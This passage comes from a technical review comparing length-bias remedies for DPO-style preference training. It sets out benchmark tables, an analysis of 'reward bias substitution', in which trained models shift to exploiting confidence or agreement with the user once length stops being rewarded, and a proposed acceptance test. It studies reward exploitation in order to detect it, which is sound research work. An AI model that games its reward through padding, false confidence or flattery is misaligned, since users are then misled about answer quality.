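| SamPO | 17.60% | 11.77% | 339 | 32.01% | 28.97% | 375 |
| SimPO, released model | – | – | – | 43.42% | 39.72% | 387 |

On Tulu2, R-DPO controlled length best, with answers 12 tokens shorter than the starting model's, but SamPO had better win rates. A developer who must keep answers at their original length might prefer R-DPO, since its LC win rate was still 3.4 points above the starting model's.

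On Tulu2, SimPO's LC win rate ended below the starting model's 9.99%, and its GSM8K score fell from 40.6 to 29.6. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, however, SimPO came within a point of SamPO at the same average length.

The released SimPO model scored 12 points higher than the one Lu and colleagues trained, but SimPO's developers had trained it on an augmented version of the data. The difference suggests that changing the responses can matter more than changing how the loss handles length, although the training settings may also have differed. It is not evidence that SimPO's loss is better than SamPO. On the five other benchmarks, the released model averaged 60.5, lower than both Lu and colleagues' SimPO model (64.1) and the starting model (61.1).

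Lu and colleagues' tests with Pythia 2.8B also covered R-DPO and SimPO, with win rates against the starting model as before.

| Method | Dialogues, win rate | Tokens | TL;DR, win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 74.5% | 250 | 61.0% | 54 |
| R-DPO | 69.0% | 246 | 58.1% | 47 |
| SimPO | 78.9% | 15 | 33.3% | 32 |
| SamPO | 82.8% | 113 | 65.7% | 70 |
| DPO plus imitation | 86.1% | 41 | 45.7% | 41 |

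SimPO won 79% of the dialogue comparisons with answers of 15 tokens. In one case, the dataset's preferred response was "I'll give you the links." and the SimPO model wrote only "Sure!". Lu and colleagues think GPT-4 may reward such answers because it has to choose between two responses. On the summaries, SimPO's short outputs lost two thirds of the comparisons, and some were ungrammatical.

The method in the last row adds ordinary imitation training on the chosen responses to the DPO loss. This also limits length, because the model keeps training on responses of the length found in the data. It had the best win rate on the dialogues but did badly on the summaries. On AlpacaEval, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a lower LC win rate after training with this method (20.6%) than before.

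R-DPO's dialogue length in Lu and colleagues' table is hard to reconcile with Park and colleagues' results, which showed a large reduction with the same model and dataset. The table also gives the same length, 246.28 tokens, for another method, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

Both teams trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, so their differences from plain DPO should be similar.

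| Change from plain DPO | One pass: LC | Tokens | Three passes: LC | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-DPO | +0.9 | −75 | +4.2 | −45 |
| SimPO | −1.1 | −19 | +8.1 | −47 |
| SamPO | +0.6 | −25 | +8.8 | −47 |
| LD-DPO | +3.8 | −85 | – | – |

R-DPO ranks ahead of SamPO and SimPO in Liu and colleagues' run, which used one pass, but behind both in Lu and colleagues' run, which used three. The number of passes or the other differences in training settings could explain this. The evaluations must also have differed, because even before preference training the model's LC win rate was 38.28% in one paper and 22.92% in the other. LD-DPO's 44.00% therefore cannot be meaningfully compared with SamPO's 32.01%.

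In each paper, the team's own method scored best among the length remedies on AlpacaEval. This can happen without bad faith, because researchers understand their own method better and spend more time on its settings. Liu and colleagues could also pick the best of ten values of α for LD-DPO. If every score had an independent random error of one point, the best of ten equally good settings would look about 1.5 points better than it was. LD-DPO's leads over the best of R-DPO, SimPO and SamPO were between 0.1 and 2.9 points. The real inflation is probably smaller, because neighbouring values of α give similar models and all of them answer the same prompts, but it could still account for a good part of the lead.

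One setting per method is a poor basis for comparison because answer length changes with the setting. SamPO's average answer ranged from 317 to 424 tokens as Lu and colleagues varied β, and R-DPO's λ is designed to control length. A fairer test would run each method at several settings and compare quality at equal answer lengths.

### The MultiPref test of September 2026

Ferrara and colleagues included R-DPO and SamPO as baselines when they tested their method, BA-DPO. They used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons over 5,323 prompts. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each comparison. After dropping ties, the team used each of the remaining 30,847 judgments as a separate training example.

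The labels strongly favour longer responses. In 59% of the judgments, one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and the longer response won 73% of those. That is a log-odds of 0.99, four times the upper limit for UltraFeedback.

BA-DPO adds a bias term b to the margin. In the simplest version, b is +θ if the chosen response is at least 1.5 times as long as the rejected one, −θ if the rejected response is at least 1.5 times as long as the chosen one, and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts θ along with the model, so nobody has to choose it. A second version also estimates a separate bias for each annotator, but the two versions performed alike on length.

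The team fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters. All methods used β = 0.1, the same starting model and 1,000 steps of 32 judgments each, which is slightly more than one pass through the data. They ran each method with three random seeds and sampled answers of up to 512 tokens each to 300 held-out prompts.

They measured length and also how well the implicit reward predicted the annotators' choices on held-out pairs. The "accuracy difference" in the table is the accuracy on pairs where one response is much longer minus the accuracy on pairs where the two responses are similar in length. A large positive value means the implicit reward reflects the annotators' preference for longer responses.

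| | 0.5B, tokens | Accuracy difference | 8B, tokens | Accuracy difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 288.6 | – | 309.7 | – |
| Plain DPO | 384.5 | 0.126 | 378.2 | 0.095 |
| SamPO | 420.9 | 0.088 | 382.8 | 0.061 |
| R-DPO, λ = 0.005 | 310.8 | −0.040 | 317.4 | −0.038 |
| BA-DPO, one θ | 341.3 | 0.019 | 343.9 | 0.034 |

With SamPO, the smaller model's answers were 36 tokens longer than with plain DPO. That difference is far larger than the variation between seeds, and the 512-token limit may have hidden part of it. At 8B, the two methods produced answers of about equal length.

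The labels may explain this, and may also explain the very short answers in *Style-Debiased DPO*, where the bias favored short answers. SamPO does not change which response wins, and by keeping margins small it may let the model keep learning the bias for longer. SamPO's models moved further from the starting model than plain DPO's, with a KL divergence per token of 0.044 against 0.033 at 0.5B and 0.022 against 0.018 at 8B. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, especially as SamPO's implicit reward depended less on length than plain DPO's.

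R-DPO removed 77% of plain DPO's growth in length at 0.5B and 89% at 8B, but its accuracy difference turned negative. In a similar run with an earlier starting model, R-DPO's implicit reward matched the annotators' preferences on only 47% of the pairs in which one response was much longer. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that R-DPO reversed the length bias instead of removing it.

The reversal may only mean that λ was too high. BA-DPO's θ settled at about 0.8 for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger one. With λ = 0.005, R-DPO's offset passes 0.8 at a gap of 160 tokens and keeps growing. If the accuracy difference falls linearly as λ rises, it would reach zero at λ = 0.0038 for the smaller model and 0.0036 for the larger one. Answers would then average about 330 tokens, slightly fewer than BA-DPO's. The team did not test these values, so R-DPO with a well-chosen λ might match their method.

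They tested λ = 0.02, which they describe as the published value, in a single run. Answers shrank to 138 tokens, less than half the starting model's length. On pairs where one response was much longer, the implicit reward's agreement with the annotators fell to 29%. Always choosing the shorter response would give about 27%, so the implicit reward was almost always favoring the shorter one.

The common starting model, repeated seeds and human labels make this a more careful test than the two on UltraFeedback, though BA-DPO's developers ran it. It is weaker evidence about quality, because a reward model scored the answers and, at 8B, ranked methods with longer answers higher. A lower score for R-DPO could therefore reflect only its shorter answers. The test also left out LD-DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO, and both models it used date from 2024.

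### Comparisons still missing

None of these tests both balanced the data and changed the loss on the same pairs. Lu and colleagues came closest with their two subsets of UltraFeedback, but they selected pairs in a way that made the length bias extreme instead of removing it. The calculation for R-DPO suggests that reweighting within bands and R-DPO with a matching λ should behave alike early in training. A developer could check this by adding two runs to the four-run test of data and loss, one with plain DPO on reweighted pairs and one with R-DPO on the original pairs.

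All three comparisons also omit length-normalized DPO in its usual form. Lu and colleagues tested only a version that multiplies the averages by the pair's mean length. Olmo 3 used the usual form successfully, but combined it with a cap on length gaps.

None of the teams combined methods either, although the common form allows it. R-DPO's offset acts on a bias in the labels, and LD-DPO's token weights act on the sum of token log-probabilities. A dataset like MultiPref could need both. In that case, adding them one at a time would be safer, because their combined effect may make the answers too short.

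### Choosing a method

The choice of method should start with how strongly the labels favour length. That is the most obvious difference between MultiPref and UltraFeedback, which gave opposite results for SamPO. If guessing the longer response gets well over half the labels right, the developer should correct for that first. If there are more pairs than the training needs, the simplest correction is to match within bands and cap the length gap. If there are few pairs, reweighting or R-DPO keeps all of them.

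The logistic regression on the length gap gives a starting value for λ in R-DPO. In the MultiPref test, θ settled at 70 to 80% of the log-odds in the raw labels, so about three quarters of the regression's coefficient is a reasonable first try. Runs at half and twice that value would show whether answers are becoming too short.

If the labels are nearly balanced and the answers still get longer, the developer should change the token weights. LD-DPO has the best published results for shortening answers, but it requires tuning α. SamPO adds no setting to tune, so it suits a developer who can do only one run, but it shortens answers less reliably.

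Length-normalized DPO is the easiest option when the training code stores only totals, but its β has to be tuned again. It would need a β of 20 to match the expected margin of SamPO with β = 0.1 and a shared length of 200 tokens. Olmo 3 uses a β of 5, so a search from 5 to 20 covers both values.

| Situation | Method to try first | First setting |
|---|---|---|
| Labels favour long responses, many pairs | Match within bands and cap the gap, then plain DPO | Cap of 100 tokens |
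| Labels favour long responses, few pairs | R-DPO or reweighting | λ = ¾ of the regression coefficient |
| Labels balanced, several runs possible | LD-DPO | α = 0.5 |
| Labels balanced, one run possible | SamPO | Same β as plain DPO |
| Only total log-probabilities available | Length-normalized DPO | β = 5 |
| Not enough memory for a reference model | SimPO | β = 2, γ = 1, then a search |

SimPO is last because its results were the least predictable. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it nearly matched SamPO in one team's tests but fell below plain DPO in the other's, and it made Tulu2 worse. Computing the reference model's log-probabilities before training also saves memory, so few developers will need to drop the reference model for that reason alone.

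If the main aim is to stop answers from growing at all, R-DPO and LD-DPO are the better choices, because they are the only methods here that repeatedly brought average length back to its starting level or below. For mathematics and code, where the decisive step may come late, length-normalized DPO is safer than LD-DPO with a low α, because it gives every token in a response the same weight. R-DPO also keeps the whole response, but it penalizes a necessary derivation as much as padding, so λ should be lower or zero for mathematics and code pairs.

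## Checking that responses became shorter without becoming worse

A remedy for length bias works if the model cuts padding but keeps what users need. Papers on these methods mostly report mean length and AlpacaEval win rates, and a model can do well on both while omitting needed content.

### Two models with the same scores

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a plain DPO model and then applies two different length remedies to the same preference pairs. One remedy produces Model P, which learns to drop padding, and the other produces Model C, which learns to drop content. Of the test prompts, 40% are short questions, 40% ask for general advice and 20% are detailed tasks, such as drafting a contract.

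| Mean tokens | Plain DPO | Model P | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 140 | 60 | 140 |
| General advice | 350 | 300 | 350 |
| Detailed tasks | 800 | 780 | 520 |
| All prompts | 356 | 300 | 300 |

Both remedies cut mean length by 16%, but shorter phrasing is only one possible cause. Missing content, refusals and answers that stop at the token limit also lower the mean.

Suppose an AI judge compares each model with plain DPO. Model P wins half the comparisons on every type of prompt, so its raw and LC win rates are both 50%. Model C also wins half on short questions and general advice, but only 30% on detailed tasks, because its contracts lack clauses. Its raw win rate is 46%, but its LC win rate is still 50%.

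The regression behind the LC win rate produces this result because Model C loses only where its answers are shorter. If every answer has the mean length for its prompt type, Model C's detailed answers are 2.5 standard deviations shorter than plain DPO's. Leaving out the instruction term and the penalty on φ, the best fit has φ ≈ 0.86:

$$\sigma\big(0.86 \times \tanh(-2.5)\big) \approx 0.30, \qquad \sigma(0) = 0.50$$

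The regression can't distinguish a judge's preference for long answers from an objection to missing content, so setting the length term to zero removes the whole loss in either case.

The LC win rate also depends on the judge, and it does not fully remove the effect of length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which one model's LC win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. If a model's answers are almost always shorter than the baseline's, the correction must also extrapolate to lengths the model rarely produces.

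Model C's raw win rate does fall, but on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts a 4-point gap between two models could be chance. Raw win rates can also mislead in either direction. A judge biased toward length would score Model P lower for removing padding, while GPT-4 often preferred SimPO's 15-token replies in the dialogue test.

### How correcting one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting for length can also change what the model learns to exploit. Rewards usually favour several correlated features that are only partly related to quality, such as length, a confident tone and agreement with the user. If a developer removes the reward for length, training can still increase the others, which they call reward bias substitution.

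When training stops rewarding length, the model is likely to learn to sound more confident instead. Reward models tend to score hedged answers lower even when they are correct. A length penalty further discourages hedging, because words such as "probably" and lists of exceptions take up tokens.

Substitution therefore requires that the reward still favours another unwanted feature and that this feature is correlated with length. A developer will miss it if they check the correction only on a fixed set of responses, because the trained model writes different ones. The paper classifies corrections by what happens to the trained model's own outputs:

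| | No other unwanted feature changed | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rose | Success | Contaminated success |
| Quality stayed the same | No visible effect | Neutral substitution |
| Quality fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the score includes each response's true quality. They keep the reward, the correction and the responses constant, and show that four different starting models lead to the four outcomes.

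Under a companion theorem, a developer can tell the outcomes apart by measuring quality and every unwanted feature in the outputs of the models trained with and without the correction. This follows almost directly from the definitions in the table. The theorem also assumes a measure of true quality, which developers rarely have for open-ended answers. AlpacaEval judges the model's own outputs, so it falls outside the impossibility proof, but it doesn't report changes in confidence or agreement with the user.

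The main experiment used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to each prompt against one another. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model and subtracted a penalty from its score for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four seeds and tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open-ended factual questions from TriviaQA.

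| Penalty per 100 tokens | Mean tokens | MMLU | TriviaQA | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 61% | 56% | 80% |
| 4 | 188 | 61% | 52% | 82% |
| 8 | 170 | 62% | 41% | 84% |

With the larger penalty, answers became 17% shorter and accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 points. The model's stated confidence rose slightly and became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. The runs without a penalty stayed at the starting model's accuracy, so the penalty caused the drop in accuracy.

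This is good evidence that a length penalty can harm factual accuracy without affecting MMLU. It is weaker evidence for substitution, because confidence rose by only 4 points and the researchers did not test whether the reward depended more on confidence after the penalty. The penalty may have been too strong. The researchers also used only one starting model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

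Another experiment shows how a check on pooled data can mislead. The researchers applied a published length correction to five reward models, which then chose the best of 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts together, but rose from 0.103 to 0.116 among answers to the same prompt, which are the answers the models choose between. Three of the models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones.

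Neither experiment trained a model with DPO. Ferrara and colleagues provide some evidence from DPO. They added two biases to UltraFeedback by signing responses with names that suggested a gender and a race. Correcting for one bias removed only part of it and left the other in the model. This shows that an uncorrected bias can persist, but not that correcting another bias makes it stronger.

### The paper's verdict on SamPO and R-DPO

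Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on reducing bias and found none with enough evidence to certify success. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting. Twelve showed quality rising but did not measure enough other features. The remaining thirteen were undetermined, including SamPO, SimPO and LMPO, another loss without a reference model.

The paper's formal analysis covers corrections applied directly to a reward. SamPO and SimPO change the loss and train a new model with its own implicit reward. Researchers can therefore classify these methods only by comparing the outputs of models trained with and without the change. The paper predicts that its impossibility result extends to such methods but does not prove it. It says the SamPO experiments do not separate any change in quality from the reduction in length, and it finds no measurements of other unwanted features in them.

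R-DPO is one of the methods with evidence that it made responses worse. In Park and colleagues' summarization test at β = 0.05, its length penalty lowered the win rate from about 56% to 45% at one strength and 44% at the other. Park and colleagues said the difference was not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was.

With 256 prompts, the larger drop is about 2.7 standard errors. That would be convincing in a single planned comparison, but Park and colleagues tested 12 settings with a penalty. If those comparisons were independent, at least one difference that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time. An independent run with Llama-2-70B also produced shorter answers with a flat or lower LC win rate. The evidence against R-DPO at particular penalty strengths is therefore suggestive.

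### The best reply for SamPO

The verdict on SamPO seems too harsh by the paper's own standard. The paper accepts a higher length-controlled win rate with shorter answers as a gain in quality for a method that augments a reward model's training data. Lu and colleagues reported the same kind of result for SamPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. SamPO arguably belongs with the twelve methods that improved quality but weren't measured on enough other features.

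Lu and colleagues also tested the models on benchmarks with fixed answers, where a judge's preference for length can't affect the scores. On the four benchmarks other than IFEval, which sometimes requires long answers, switching from plain DPO to SamPO changed the average from 65.5 to 65.8 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 55.2 to 54.9 for Tulu2-13B. These results give no sign that shorter answers came with a loss of knowledge or arithmetic ability, though they don't show that SamPO made the models more accurate.

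The human ratings of the 72B model are better evidence of a gain. Annotators did not have to choose between a long and a short answer, so a preference for longer answers is unlikely to explain all of SamPO's 10-point lead on logical reasoning. But without output lengths, we can't tell whether the model improved while writing less.

This reply does not rule out substitution. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and Lamparth and colleagues' model kept its MMLU score while losing 15 points on TriviaQA. The fourth benchmark, GSM8K, requires written answers but tests school mathematics. Lu and colleagues could remove much of the doubt by testing their DPO and SamPO models on TriviaQA and recording how confident the answers are.

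### An acceptance test

The developer should compare the new model with the starting model and with a plain DPO model trained on the same pairs, using the same prompts and sampling settings. They should set the pass marks before seeing any results. These are the invented results for the two hypothetical models:

| | Plain DPO | Model P | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy, longer response chosen | 75% | 70% | 44% |
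| Held-out accuracy, shorter response chosen | 50% | 62% | 81% |
| Open-ended factual questions correct | 56% | 56% | 48% |
| Required points covered in detailed tasks | 85% | 84% | 61% |

1. Plot the distribution of output lengths for each type of prompt. This reveals leftover verbosity, such as Model C's 140 tokens on short questions, which its lower overall mean hides. The developer should also count answers that reach the token limit without an end token, because those are cut off. A second peak at a few tokens would expose collapses like SamPO's two-word answers in *Style-Debiased DPO*.

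2. Compare quality at matched length. The developer trains each method at several settings and has a judge compare runs whose answers are about equally long on each type of prompt. If the new method loses its advantage at equal length, the advantage came from length. ODIN, a reward model that separates length from quality, shows why matching matters. Its developers found better answers at equal length, while another team found no advantage when comparing answers of 206 and 261 tokens. If the new method has no run with detailed answers as long as plain DPO's, the developer should try a weaker setting before drawing a conclusion.

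3. Measure the implicit reward's accuracy on held-out pairs, separately for pairs where the longer response was chosen and pairs where the shorter one was. Accuracy well below 50% on the first group and high accuracy on the second indicate a reversed preference for short answers, as with R-DPO in Ferrara and colleagues' test. If both groups are equally large, Model C's overall accuracy is 62.5%, the same as plain DPO's, so the average hides the reversal. Testing only pairs where people preferred the shorter response would hide it too, because a model that always picked the shorter one would score 100%. The developer should repeat the calculation with each response's average log-ratio, since the sum itself depends on length.

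4. Run tasks with checkable answers, including mathematics, code and open-ended factual questions. Lower accuracy reveals missing reasoning, lost knowledge or answers cut off before the result. Running the failures again with twice the token limit helps to separate these causes, because answers that were only cut off should recover. On 1,000 factual questions, the 8-point gap between Models P and C would be well beyond chance. The developer should also ask for the model's confidence in each answer and check whether it abandons correct answers when a user objects. These checks can detect two of the substitutes that Lamparth and colleagues describe.

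5. Test prompts that need long answers. Before reading any outputs, the developer lists the points that each answer must contain, such as the termination clause in a contract or the side effects in medical advice. A low share of covered points reveals missing content. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Bu and colleagues (2025) in which length-balanced data more than doubled a reward model's failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. A checklist can reward an answer for mentioning everything, so graders should also count errors and irrelevant passages.

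6. Repeat the training with at least three seeds for both the new method and plain DPO, and report every run. This reveals results that depend on a lucky run. At the stronger penalty in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy ran from 29% to 52%, so a single run could have made the damage look either mild or severe. They also recommend repeating the test with a second starting model from a different family, because the same correction can have different effects on different models.

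Model C fails because it still pads short answers, favors shorter responses even when people chose the longer one, and omits required content. Model P passes if its answers are still good when compared with answers of similar length and its results are similar across the seeds.
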